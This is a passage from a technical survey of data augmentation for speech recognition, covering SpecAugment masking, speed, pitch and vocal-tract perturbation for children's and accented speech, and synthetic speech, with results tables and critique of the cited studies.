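*Frequency masking* draws a width $f$ between 0 and $F$ and hides $f$ neighbouring bands for the whole utterance. *Time masking* draws a width $t$ between 0 and $T$ and hides $t$ neighbouring frames in every band. No single time mask can cover more than a fraction $p$ of the utterance. Both methods set the hidden cells to zero, which is the average value because the spectrogram has already been shifted to have a mean of zero. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains that the masks are blocks because neighbouring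 frames are so similar that hiding a single one removes little information.

Park and colleagues chose four sets of values by hand and named them after the training data they had in mind.

| Policy | $W$ | $F$ | Frequency masks | $T$ | $p$ | Time masks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LibriSpeech basic | 80 | 27 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| LibriSpeech double | 80 | 27 | 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Switchboard mild | 40 | 15 | 2 | 70 | 0.2 | 2 |
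| Switchboard strong | 40 | 27 | 2 | 70 | 0.2 | 2 |

Suppose we apply LibriSpeech double to a 10-second utterance with 1,000 frames and 80 bands. Each frequency mask is between 0 and 27 bands wide, or 13.5 on average, so two masks hide an average of 27 of the 80 bands, or about a third. Two time masks average 50 frames each and hide 100 of the 1,000 frames, or a tenth. Masks that overlap hide somewhat less. Together, the frequency and time masks hide a little more than a third of the spectrogram on average, and at most they hide 54 bands and two seconds.

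The same policy hides a much larger share of a short utterance. At two seconds, the time masks would hide half the frames on average if they didn't overlap. With $p$ = 0.2, the Switchboard policies limit each mask to 40 frames at that length. *Wav2Aug* (Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli, 2026) tested both kinds of policy on one-second voice commands. LibriSpeech basic, which can mask an entire clip, raised the error rate from 4.1% to 5.1%, while Switchboard mild lowered it to 3.6%.

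A one-second mask can hide two or three words that remain in the transcript. Such a mask only loosely meets the requirement that augmentation preserve the label, since a listener could recover those words only by guessing from the context.

### The 2019 results

Park and colleagues trained Listen, Attend and Spell, an encoder-decoder recogniser made of recurrent networks, which process the frames in order and carry information from one to the next. With masking, WER on LibriSpeech fell from 12.5% to 6.8% on test-other, the harder of the two test sets, and from 4.1% to 2.8% on test-clean. For telephone speech, they trained on 300 hours of Switchboard, and masking lowered WER on CallHome, a separate collection of calls, from 21.6% to 14.6%. None of these recognisers had a separate language model to help choose likely word sequences, but those trained with masking still beat the best published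 systems of the time, including systems that had one.

Masking accounts for only part of the CallHome improvement. The 21.6% baseline matches the score of a smaller network with a shorter training schedule, while the 14.6% came from a larger network that trained for about 24 days. When Park and colleagues held the network and schedule fixed, the Switchboard mild masking policy lowered WER from 21.6% to 16.1% on CallHome and from 11.2% to 8.5% on Switchboard's own test calls. These are relative reductions of 25% and 24%, so masking helped about as much on the less familiar CallHome calls as on the Switchboard calls.

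They also removed one alteration at a time from LibriSpeech basic. With all three, WER on test-other was 10.0%. It rose to 11.0% without frequency masking and to 10.9% without time masking, but only to 10.1% without time warping. Warping also takes the most computation, so they recommend dropping it first.

A network overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data, and underfits if it hasn't learned even the training data well. Park and colleagues found that masking turned overfitting into underfitting. Networks trained with masks underfitted both the original training recordings and the masked ones. The standard remedies for underfitting are a larger network and longer training, and both helped more with masking. Without masks, going from their smallest network to their largest lowered WER on test-other from 13.3% to 12.9%. With LibriSpeech double, it lowered WER from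 8.3% to 7.7%. Doubling the length of training lowered the smallest network's WER by only 0.1 points without masks and by 0.9 points with them.

Nguyen, Stüker and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition Training with On-the-Fly Data Augmentation*, did not see this reversal. Their recognisers reached about the same loss on the original Switchboard training data with and without masks, although masking greatly reduced the loss on held-out data. WER on the combined Switchboard and CallHome test calls fell from 17.4% to 14.1% for a recurrent network and from 16.1% to 14.3% for a Transformer. They suggest that the Transformer gained less because it overfitted less without masking. Masking can evidently help without making a model underfit.

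### Masking compared with simulated noise

The follow-up by Park and colleagues is more directly relevant to natural shift. They trained a streaming recogniser, which transcribes speech while the person is still talking, on the Google Multidomain Dataset, a large collection of speech from several domains. Their baseline was the room simulator from the Google Home work. They applied two frequency masks and two time masks of up to 50 frames, without warping.

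The five test sets were search queries, the same queries with simulated noise and reverberation, audiobooks read by a speech synthesiser, telephone speech, and YouTube. In the "mixture" row, the training data was 80% clean speech with masks and 20% simulated noisy speech without masks.

| Training data | Search | Noisy search | Synthesised audiobook | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
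| Clean | 6.7% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Simulated noise | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Frequency masks only | 6.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Frequency and time masks | 6.2% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Masks on top of simulated noise | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| Mixture | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Masking beat simulated noise on every set except the one that Google had made noisy with the same simulator. Simulated noise won by more than 3 points on that set, so a team that tested only on noisy search queries would have picked the method that does worse on telephone calls and YouTube videos. The mixture beat simulated noise on all five sets, and was at most 0.1 points worse than masking alone on the four where masking had won.

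Adding masks to simulated noise gave worse results than simulated noise alone on most test sets. In Park and colleagues' table, the masks lowered the error rate on only two of the five, from 4.6% to 4.5% on the audiobooks and from 11.8% to 10.8% on YouTube. Their results text describes the combination as worse on all test sets, but the introduction has the more accurate "most domains". A plausible reason for the losses is that the masks remove some of the speech that the noise left audible.

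These results are weaker evidence on natural shift than they look. The training collection spans several domains that Park and colleagues don't list, so some of the test sets may be in-distribution. They count the computer-voiced audiobooks among the "natural" sets, apparently because nobody added noise to them. They also report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the gaps of 0.1 mean little. The gains on telephone speech and YouTube are large enough to take seriously.

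### Speech from unfamiliar sources

Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner test in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*. They trained a streaming recogniser only on search queries, with simulated noise and some of the audio reduced to telephone bandwidth. Masking lowered WER from 4.9% to 4.6% on search queries, from 48.6% to 16.5% on synthesised audiobooks and from 67.0% to 52.9% on YouTube. Masking therefore helped even on top of simulated noise, and it helped far more on the out-of-distribution audio than on search queries.

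The main trouble with the unfamiliar audio was its length. Half the training queries lasted less than 4.8 seconds, whereas half the audiobook recordings lasted over a minute and the videos ran from 2 to 10 minutes. Chiu and colleagues had also trained a recogniser on short YouTube clips, and it sometimes stopped outputting words on long videos. They then imitated long speech more directly by starting each training utterance with the network's memory of the previous one. Adding this technique to masking cut WER on YouTube from 52.9% to 27.3%, a much larger gain than masking alone had achieved, but WER on search rose to 5.1%.

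Results from the YouTube recogniser roughly separate the effect of recording length from that of other differences. On recordings from a call centre, an unfamiliar source, masking lowered WER from 27.6% to 21.5%. When Chiu and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping 16-second pieces before recognition, which mostly removes the length problem, masking lowered WER only from 22.4% to 20.3%. This 9% relative reduction is about the same as the 10% on long YouTube videos under the same procedure, so masking gave no special advantage on the unfamiliar source once the length problem was mostly removed.

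### Hybrid recognisers

Masking spread from encoder-decoder models to *hybrid* systems. In these, a neural network estimates which fragment of a speech sound each frame belongs to, and a separate dictionary and language model assemble the words. The network takes a short window of frames as input, and its training labels are tied to exact times, so warping the whole utterance would misalign the labels with the sound. *Frame-Level SpecAugment for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hybrid ASR Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore altered each 41-frame window separately and kept its centre frame fixed.

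They tested the method on requests to Apple's virtual assistant. With 1,000 hours of Japanese training data, WER was 6.45% without masks, 6.13% with one set of masks per utterance and 6.01% with separate masks for each window. With the full training sets for four languages, which ranged from 6,300 to 25,000 hours, WER on requests and dictation fell by 0.5% to 4.5% in relative terms. These gains are far smaller than those on LibriSpeech. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of Japanese training data from 100 to 8,000 hours, masking helped less as the data grew, and it helped roughly as much as doubling the data.

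Only 5% to 10% of the training audio had telephone bandwidth, so tests on such audio measure performance on a channel that was rare in training. With 1,000 hours of training audio, masking cut WER by 9.8% on telephone-bandwidth speech and 6.8% on full-bandwidth speech. With 9,600 hours, it cut WER by 1.7% on telephone-bandwidth speech and 3.8% on full-bandwidth speech. Time warping, which did almost nothing for full-bandwidth speech, lowered WER on the telephone-bandwidth test by a further 5%. Li and colleagues suggest that warping reduces the mismatch between the two channels, but it's hard to see how moving frames in time would make up for missing high frequencies, and the test set contained only 8 hours of audio.

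Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, found a case where masking hurt. They trained a hybrid system on the clean speech of Aurora4, a benchmark whose test set includes six kinds of noise and unfamiliar microphones. In their best baseline setup, masking the usual spectrogram features raised average WER from 19.1% to 21.4%. Their mixture of filtering, white noise and simulated echoes lowered it to 13.4%.

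Masking had opposite effects that the average doesn't show. It lowered WER on clean speech through unfamiliar microphones from 18.2% to 15.5%, but raised it on noisy speech through the training microphone from 12.0% to 15.8%. The improvement with unfamiliar microphones also appeared in the two other setups tested, although in one of them it was less than one percentage point.

### General regularisation or tolerance of missing sound

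There are two main explanations for why masking works. It may act as a regulariser, stopping the network from memorising details of the training recordings. It may also train the recogniser to work from partial information, which would help when a slammed door covers a syllable or a phone line removes the high frequencies. Both could be true, but they imply different effects under natural shift. If masking only regularises, it should improve robustness about as much as more data or any other regulariser that raises in-distribution accuracy by the same amount. If it trains the recogniser to tolerate missing information, it should help most with shifts that remove part of the sound.

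Much of the evidence favours regularisation. The benefit of masking shrinks with more data, and the reductions on Switchboard and CallHome were nearly equal. Chiu and colleagues reproduced most of the benefit on audiobooks without masking. They trained their search recogniser normally for 50,000 steps, then froze the encoder and trained only the part that predicts the next word-piece from the text so far. WER on the audiobooks was 14.0%, compared with 45.1% when they kept training the whole network, because the encoder had been overfitting to search queries.

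The telephone column in Google's table is the best evidence that masking teaches a recogniser to tolerate missing frequencies. Compared with clean training, frequency masks alone reduced WER by 22% on telephone speech, 4% on search and 6% on noisy search, and slightly increased it on audiobooks and YouTube. On the usual mel scale, frequencies above the telephone's 4,000-hertz limit take up about a quarter of the rows in a spectrogram that reaches 8,000 hertz, which would be about 31 of Google's 128 bands. Each mask could hide up to 27 bands, so the recogniser had been trained on something close to a telephone spectrogram. The microphone result on Aurora4 also supports this explanation, since microphones differ in which frequencies they pick up. However, simulated noise reduced Google's telephone WER by slightly more than frequency masks did, so training with missing bands can't be the only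 thing that helps on telephone speech.

Oglic and colleagues take their overall result as a sign that masking mainly counters memorisation in recurrent networks, which their system didn't use. But their network's input was only 11 frames long, and a single time mask could hide 10 of them. Such a mask would leave almost no context for filling the gap, so the tolerance explanation also predicts a poor result.

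A variant called semantic masking lines up the masks with whole words, so the recogniser must infer each hidden word from its neighbours, as *Effective Decoder Masking for Transformer Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes. The method requires the start and end times of each word, and errors in those times put the masks in the wrong place. It might also make the recogniser less accurate under domain shift, because the recogniser relies more on context, which is less helpful when the subject is unfamiliar.

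To separate the explanations, researchers could tune another regulariser until it gives the same in-distribution WER as masking, then compare the two on shifts that remove sound, such as telephone lines, and shifts that don't, such as new accents. Chiu and colleagues came close to the first half of this test by adding random noise to the network's weights. The WER on search was 4.7%, almost the same as the 4.6% with masking, but on long audiobooks it was 31.3%, compared with 16.5% with masking. Regularisers are clearly not interchangeable, but the audiobooks aren't missing any sound, so this result doesn't support the explanation that masking teaches tolerance of missing sound either. Another control would hide the same number of cells, but scattered singly instead of in blocks. The network could fill these small holes from neighbouring cells, so its input would still be disturbed but it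 would get little practice at handling missing stretches.

### Adapting the masks

Fixed masks suit some utterances better than others, as the arithmetic for short recordings showed. In the follow-up, Park and colleagues made both the number of time masks and their maximum width proportional to the length of the recording:

$$m_T=\min\big(20,\lfloor p_M\tau\rfloor\big),\qquad T=\lfloor p_S\tau\rfloor$$

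With both ratios at 0.04, WER fell from 6.8% to 6.0% on test-other and from 2.8% to 2.6% on test-clean. It isn't clear that adaptation was the reason. A 10-second utterance gets 20 time masks of up to 40 frames, which would hide an average of 40% of the frames if none overlapped, compared with 10% under LibriSpeech double. A fixed policy with that much masking might have done as well. On the Google Multidomain Dataset, none of the adaptive policies tried beat the fixed one.

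Later methods adapt the masking to how well training is going. SapAugment ranks the utterances in each batch by loss and alters the easiest ones most, on the theory that a hard example becomes useless if too much of it is missing. Lu and Li (2024), in *Sample-Adaptive Data Augmentation with Progressive Scheduling*, used the losses themselves instead of ranks and made adaptive masking more frequent as training went on. With 100 hours of LibriSpeech training data, WER on test-other was 26.8% without masks, 23.3% with fixed masks, 22.7% with SapAugment and 21.5% with their method. But WER was 23.1% when they used their method from the start of training, so nearly all of its improvement over fixed masks depended on starting from a model already partly trained with fixed masks.

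Li, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy-based Approach to the SpecAugment Method for Low Resource E2E ASR*, adapted the choice of alteration instead. After each pass through the data, their method measures the loss on held-out speech under time masks, frequency masks and warping, then uses the alterations with the highest loss more often. WER on test-other fell from 23.2% with fixed SpecAugment to 21.5%, again with 100 hours of training speech. It used frequency masking most and time warping least, which agrees with the 2019 ablation. WeNet, a widely used toolkit for building speech recognisers, leaves warping out of its default settings.

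All these gains were measured on test sets that match the training data. They suggest that adaptive masks help a model learn more from a small data set, but they don't show whether the masks help with natural shift.

### Masking in recent recognisers

Masking is still the standard augmentation for speech recognition. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli call SpecAugment the dominant method in 2026 and name Whisper and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio among the large systems that have used it. They add that many researchers copy the 2019 settings without reporting any tuning, probably because tuning takes a lot of computation.

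They compared two of those settings with their own method, Wav2Aug, on five recognition benchmarks. Wav2Aug alters the sound wave before it is converted to a spectrogram. For each batch, it randomly picks two alterations from a pool that includes added noise, silenced stretches, removed frequency bands and speed changes. The table gives error rates averaged over five training runs.

| Benchmark and model | No augmentation | LibriSpeech basic | Switchboard mild | Wav2Aug |
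|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Voice Arabic, fine-tuned Whisper | 20.4% | 19.8% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Common Voice German, Conformer | 11.4% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| TED-LIUM 2 talks, Branchformer | 10.2% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| AISHELL-1 Mandarin, Transformer (characters) | 6.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| TIMIT, small recurrent network (speech sounds) | 16.4% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |

Wav2Aug, the broader set of alterations, did not beat masking, although Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli had designed it to. Masking reduced errors for every model, but by at most 6% for Whisper, which had already trained on a very large amount of speech, compared with 36% for the German model trained from scratch. Pretraining is only one possible reason for this difference, because the benchmarks also differ in language and size. The training and test speech came from the same collections, so the results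 in the table don't show how masking and Wav2Aug compare under natural shift.

Newer designs also change where the masks go. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 take the raw sound wave as input and have no spectrogram to mask, so engineers mask the network's internal features instead. However, a network that learns its own replacement for the spectrogram can carry information around a mask through the layers before and after the mask. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* proposes masking an ordinary frequency analysis of the sound before the learned layers receive it, which prevents this.

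The contents of the mask matter too. *Generalized SpecAugment* fills the hidden blocks with white noise instead of zeros, but *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) found that this made its recogniser significantly worse. Yet Park and colleagues added random noise to the time masks in their Google experiments because completely blank stretches had made training unstable. The instability came from a layer that rescales the network's internal values by their spread, which drops to almost zero when the input is blank.

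## Changing speed, pitch and vocal tract length to imitate other speakers

As well as adding noise and simulated room acoustics, engineers can alter the voice itself, so that they can train a recogniser on the same sentence as if several people had spoken it. The simplest way is to play the recording slightly faster or slower.

### What each operation changes

The vocal folds in the throat vibrate, and their rate sets the pitch of a voice. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, then strengthens some frequencies more than others. Phoneticians call these resonances formants, and the lowest two do most to distinguish one vowel from another. In the simplest model the tract is a tube of length $L$, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, with resonances at

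$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. With $c$ at 350 metres per second, a tube of 17.5 centimetres has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. Shorten it to 15.9 centimetres and they rise to 550, 1,650 and 2,750. Every formant rises by the same factor, 1.1, so multiplying all the frequencies in a recording by a constant is a fair imitation of a speaker with a shorter or longer vocal tract.

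*Speed perturbation* resamples the recording. If the original signal is $x(t)$, the new one is $x(\alpha t)$, and its spectrum is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat{x}\!\left(\frac{\omega}{\alpha}\right)$$

so energy at frequency $f$ moves to $\alpha f$ while the duration shrinks by the same factor. At $\alpha = 1.1$, a 10-second recording lasts 9.09 seconds, a 500-hertz formant moves to 550 hertz, and a pitch of 120 hertz becomes 132. In the spectrogram the pattern moves up by a roughly constant number of rows, because the mel scale is approximately logarithmic, and 1,000 columns become 909. Slowing a recording down leaves the top rows almost empty, which Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, say causes no trouble in practice.

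*Tempo perturbation* changes only the duration. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and moves them closer together or further apart, lining up the waveforms where they overlap. At a factor of 1.1 the recording again lasts 9.09 seconds, but the formant stays at 500 hertz.

*Vocal tract length perturbation* (VTLP) does the reverse, warping the frequency axis and leaving the timing alone. A common version multiplies frequencies by $\alpha$ up to a cut-off $f_0$, then follows a straight line that keeps the highest frequency $F$ in place:

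$$f'=\begin{cases}\alpha f & \text{if } f\le f_0\\[1ex] F-\dfrac{F-\alpha f_0}{F-f_0}\,(F-f) & \text{if } f>f_0\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=1.1$, $f_0=4{,}000$ and $F=8{,}000$, the 500-hertz formant moves to 550 hertz, 6,000 hertz moves to 6,200, and the recording still lasts 10 seconds.

Pitch shifting overlaps with the other three operations. Common tools change the tempo and then resample the result to its original length, so the formants move along with the pitch, much as they do in VTLP.

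### Results on adult speech

Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton introduced vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) in 2013. An older technique, vocal tract length normalisation, estimates a warp for each speaker that makes the voice more like a reference voice. VTLP instead picks warps at random to train the network to handle differences between speakers. According to Ko and colleagues, Jaitly and Hinton drew a warp factor for each utterance from a range such as 0.9 to 1.1 and improved the recognition of individual speech sounds on TIMIT.

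Ko and colleagues then compared the three operations on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone speech. They made copies at factors of 0.9 and 1.1, which tripled the data, and cut the number of passes from six to two to keep the amount of training about equal. The last row shows the results with all six passes.

| Training data | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original only | 13.7% | 27.7% |
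| With tempo changes | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| With VTLP | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| With VTLP and time-warping | 13.3% | 26.8% |
| With speed changes | 13.1% | 26.1% |
| With speed changes, longer training | 12.9% | 25.7% |

Speed perturbation gave the best results and takes one command in a free audio tool, which helps explain why it became the standard method. Adding time-warping to VTLP made the results worse, which is odd because the combination should come close to a change of speed, but the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

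CallHome is harder than Switchboard partly because more of its callers have foreign accents. Speed perturbation with longer training reduced WER by a relative 7% on CallHome and 6% on Switchboard, so it helped only slightly more on the less familiar calls.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On LibriSpeech, WER fell from 12.9% to 12.5%. On Mandarin broadcast news, speed perturbation had no benefit at equal computation (17.6% against 17.5%) and lowered the error rate to 17.2% only with longer training. On ASpIRE's distant speech, it lowered WER from 30.8% to 30.7%. Ko and colleagues suspect that the reverberant copies already in the training data supplied enough variation. It may matter as much that ASpIRE's main difficulty comes from the room and microphone, whose effects a change of speed does not imitate.

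### Children's voices

These methods are more promising for children's speech. *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (Chen, Na and colleagues, 2020) explains that children have shorter vocal tracts and smaller vocal folds than adults, so their formants and pitch are higher. Their speech also varies more, in sound and in language.

Chen and colleagues entered a Mandarin competition that supplied 341 hours of adult speech and under 60 hours of children's speech. They raised the pitch of the adult recordings by 2.5 to 3.7 semitones, which multiplies the frequencies by about 1.16 to 1.24, and mistakenly did the same to the children's recordings. Adding copies with changed speed, changed tempo or reverberation lowered the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, from 14.8% to 14.1% on held-out children. Adding the pitch-shifted speech and more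 copies of the children's speech with changed speed and tempo lowered it to 13.6%. They changed several things at each step, so it is unknown how much the pitch shift helped. The training data also included children, so the test provides little evidence about a shift from adults to children.

Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*, did test that shift. They trained a Dutch recogniser on 433 hours of native adult speech and tested it on a separate collection of children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers. The table gives WERs for read speech. The first row covers broadcast news from the same collection as the training data.

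| Speakers | No augmentation | Speed changes | Speed changes and masks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Native adults, news | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Native children | 42.9% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Native teenagers | 22.1% | 20.5% | 18.8% |
| Native older adults | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Non-native teenagers | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Non-native adults | 59.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

Speed perturbation lowered WER for children by 6.2 points, by far the largest gain of any group in the second collection. This fits the idea that faster playback makes an adult sound more like a child. But it isn't evidence of effective robustness, because WER fell by a larger proportion on the adult news (27%) than for children (14%). The news test has less than half an hour of audio, so its figures are rough.

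Children's speech also differs from adult speech in more than scale. *Spectral Modification Based Data Augmentation For Improving End-to-End ASR For Children's Speech* (Singh, Sailor and colleagues, 2022) warped each short segment of adult speech separately and altered the strength of the formants. With 100 hours of adult audiobooks for training, the WER on children's speech was 6.1% lower, in relative terms, than with VTLP.

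These methods all matter much less for a large pretrained recogniser. In *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024) started from the 242-million-parameter version of Whisper, which had a WER of 13.4% on American schoolchildren talking to a virtual science tutor. Fine-tuning it on 133 hours of such conversations reduced this to 9.3%. Adding pitch shifting to the fine-tuning lowered WER to 8.8%, speed perturbation to 8.9%, and VTLP and masking each to 9.0%. Combining masking with any of the others did no better than pitch shifting alone. On the development recordings, pitch shifting and VTLP slightly raised WER. Fan and colleagues suggest that Whisper may already cope with some of the variation these methods create.

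### Why an accent is not a voice

Speed perturbation raised the WER of the non-native speakers in the Dutch table by about two points on read speech and by less than half a point when they talked to a machine. Patel and Scharenborg attribute the rise to the extra copies of native speech, which they say skew the training data further towards native speakers. But the training speech was already native, so tripling it can't have changed the proportions.

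A simpler explanation is that these methods don't reproduce the differences that make up an accent. A speaker's first language affects which sounds she produces, how long she holds them and how her pitch moves through a sentence. Suppose an English speaker's formants are at 400 and 2,000 hertz in the vowel of "ship", and at 300 and 2,300 hertz in the vowel of "sheep". Many learners pronounce "ship" with something close to the second vowel. To imitate them, software would have to multiply the lower formant by 0.75 and the upper one by 1.15. Speed perturbation multiplies both by the same number, and so does VTLP below its cut-off. A factor of 1.1 gives 440 and 2,200 hertz, which is the vowel of "ship" spoken by a smaller person. Changing the tempo doesn't help either, because it changes the length of every sound in the same proportion and so keeps the rhythm the same.

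Vocal tract differences do not seem to be what makes non-native speakers hard to recognise, because warping their speech towards a reference voice helped them much less than it helped children. When Patel and Scharenborg used vocal tract length normalisation alone, fitted to native adults, WER on read speech fell from 42.9% to 38.8% for native children but only from 59.0% to 58.3% for non-native adults.

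*The NTNU System at the Interspeech 2020 Non-Native Children's Speech ASR Challenge* (2020) describes changing the speed of each word separately, because non-native children's pronunciation varied so much from word to word. This can make the rhythm uneven, but the sounds within each word stay the same.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, also tried to model accent. Their program randomly changes pitch and loudness. It also finds the loud stretches of the spectrogram, which are mostly vowels, then repeats or deletes some of the columns in those stretches, shuffles columns within a vowel, and makes the whole vowel stronger or weaker. They trained a small Whisper-style network from scratch on LibriSpeech and tested it on L2-Arctic, a set of recordings of non-native speakers reading English. WER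 fell from 56.6% without augmentation to 44.9% with it.

This improvement on accents was no better than that of methods that make no attempt to imitate a speaker. After the same amount of training, masking gave 46.1%, Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, gave 44.5%, and SpecMix, which fills the masks with pieces of other recordings, gave 44.1%. Imitation beat all three on both collections of children's speech. Liu and colleagues report a reduction of up to 19.24%, but this figure is a drop in percentage points on schoolchildren's speech, and it compares a network trained without augmentation to an augmented one trained for three times as long. At equal training the drop was 14.2 points, compared with 12.3 for masking alone.

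### Altering speech that already has an accent

Speed and pitch changes are more useful for accents when the original recordings are accented, since each copy then has the same accent in a somewhat different voice. In *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a Dutch recogniser on 380 hours of native speech and got a WER of 53.7% on non-native read speech. Adding 36 hours of training speech from the same collection as the test recordings, 14 of them non-native, cut the WER to 21.2%. Adding faster and slower copies of the non-native recordings cut it further, to 18.8%.

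Most of the improvement came from training on the real recordings. Much of it must have been due to similarities with the test data other than accent, since WER on native read speech from the same collection also fell, from 24.9% to 5.4%.

In a companion experiment with a hybrid recogniser, *Comparing data augmentation and training techniques to reduce bias against non-native accents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) altered both the native and the non-native recordings in the added data. Changing the speed lowered the word error rate on non-native read speech from 31.7% to 30.1%, and shifting the pitch by two semitones lowered it to 30.0%, but changing the volume raised it to 32.5%. Pitch shifting had a much larger effect in a single network with separate final layers for the two collections, where it lowered the error rate from 34.8% to 27.9%.

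They also report bias, defined as non-native WER minus native WER, which can fall even when recognition gets worse. When they changed the volume, WER on read speech rose for both groups, but it rose more for native speakers, so bias fell from 13.7 to 12.1 points. They report the largest reduction in bias, from 27.2 to 9.1 points, for pitch shifting with separate final layers. The same network without augmentation had a bias of 13.7 points, so about three quarters of the reduction came from the added recordings and how they trained the network on them.

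### More speakers or more accents

Collecting speech in every accent is impossible, so it helps to know which kind of variety in the training data prepares a recogniser for new accents. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) varied the number of speakers while holding the total amount of speech fixed. They fine-tuned MMS, a pretrained multilingual model with 300 million parameters. In English, the training speakers were all American, and the test speakers had Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese accents. In Spanish and Mandarin, the training speakers came from one region and the test speakers from others. The table gives character error rates on the unseen accents.

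| Language | Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 300 minutes | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 300 minutes | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 150 minutes | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Adding more recordings of a single American speaker, up to 40 hours, kept improving results on American speech, but the error rate on non-native accents stayed near 20%.

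To test accent diversity, Yong and colleagues held the number of English speakers at 20, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand speakers. The error rate on the unseen accents fell at first and then rose. Spanish showed the same pattern, and Mandarin showed no benefit. They conclude that accent coverage may matter less than people had thought. Their design supports a narrower claim, that including a few speakers with unrelated accents helped little with the test accents, since at least 16 of the 20 English speakers were still American and none of the added accents was non-native. The Dutch experiments suggest that recordings with the right accents can help a great deal.

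The fifteen speakers in the experiment on speaker numbers were real people, who differed not only in vocal tract but also in how they pronounced particular vowels, where they paused and probably what microphone they used. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped, so its result may not carry over to speed perturbation, which turns five speakers into fifteen with little computation. Warped copies should do nearly as well as new people if differences in vocal tract were enough, but they would supply none of the benefit if it came from small differences in pronunciation among Americans.

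Comparing five speakers at three speeds with fifteen real speakers would help to settle this, but Yong and colleagues didn't include altered speech. The Dutch results are discouraging because speed perturbation didn't help with non-native accents. However, that training set already had 2,897 speakers, and in Yong's English results most of the gain from adding speakers came from the first ten. Altered copies might still help a team that has recordings of only a few speakers.

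Text-to-speech can create voices that differ by more than a uniform warp. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) reports error rates of 12.6% and 18.7% on two test sets of speech that switches between languages, for Whisper fine-tuned on 100 hours of real speech and 300 hours of synthetic speech in hundreds of voices. With speed perturbation, the rates were 13.4% and 19.2%. The paper attributes the improvement to the variety of speakers, but the amount of data may also have helped, since two altered copies of the real recordings would add only about 200 hours.

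## Training on synthetic speech and converted voices

Changing the speed or pitch of a recording does not change its words or accent. Speech synthesis can change these too. Engineers can generate new audio from text or convert an existing recording to another voice or accent.

### From text to audio and from voice to voice

*Text-to-speech* turns a written sentence into sound, and the sentence serves as the transcript. Recent synthesisers can also clone a voice from a clip a few seconds long. *From Tens of Hours to Tens of Thousands* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. One component converts the clip into a speaker embedding, a vector that represents the voice. A Transformer takes this vector and the sentence as input and predicts a series of audio tokens, codes for short stretches of sound. A vocoder turns the tokens into a sound wave.

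*Voice conversion* replaces the speaker's voice in a transcribed recording but keeps the words and the accent. *Accent conversion* changes the pronunciation but keeps the words and the voice.

Text-to-speech is the only one of these methods that can prepare a recogniser for new vocabulary and topics, because an engineer can give the synthesiser any sentence. It can also supply new speakers, as voice conversion does. Accent conversion is aimed at accent shift, but converters are hard to train because the ideal training data, pairs of recordings that differ only in accent, is scarce. In *Multi-sample Synthetic Supervision for Accent Conversion*, Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2026) generate the missing half of each pair with a synthesiser. The synthesiser's accent varies between attempts, so they generate several candidates and choose among them.

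The use of synthetic speech as training data is fairly recent. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2019 paper by Rosenberg and colleagues as one of the first to show that it could improve recognition, particularly when real speech was scarce. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the problem, which remains today, that recognisers learn cues peculiar to the synthesiser that don't help with real audio.

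### Speech back-translation

Wang and Xu's team call their method speech back-translation, after a machine translation technique that uses a model working in the reverse direction to create extra training pairs. A recogniser turns speech into text, so the reverse model here is the synthesiser, which turns text into speech.

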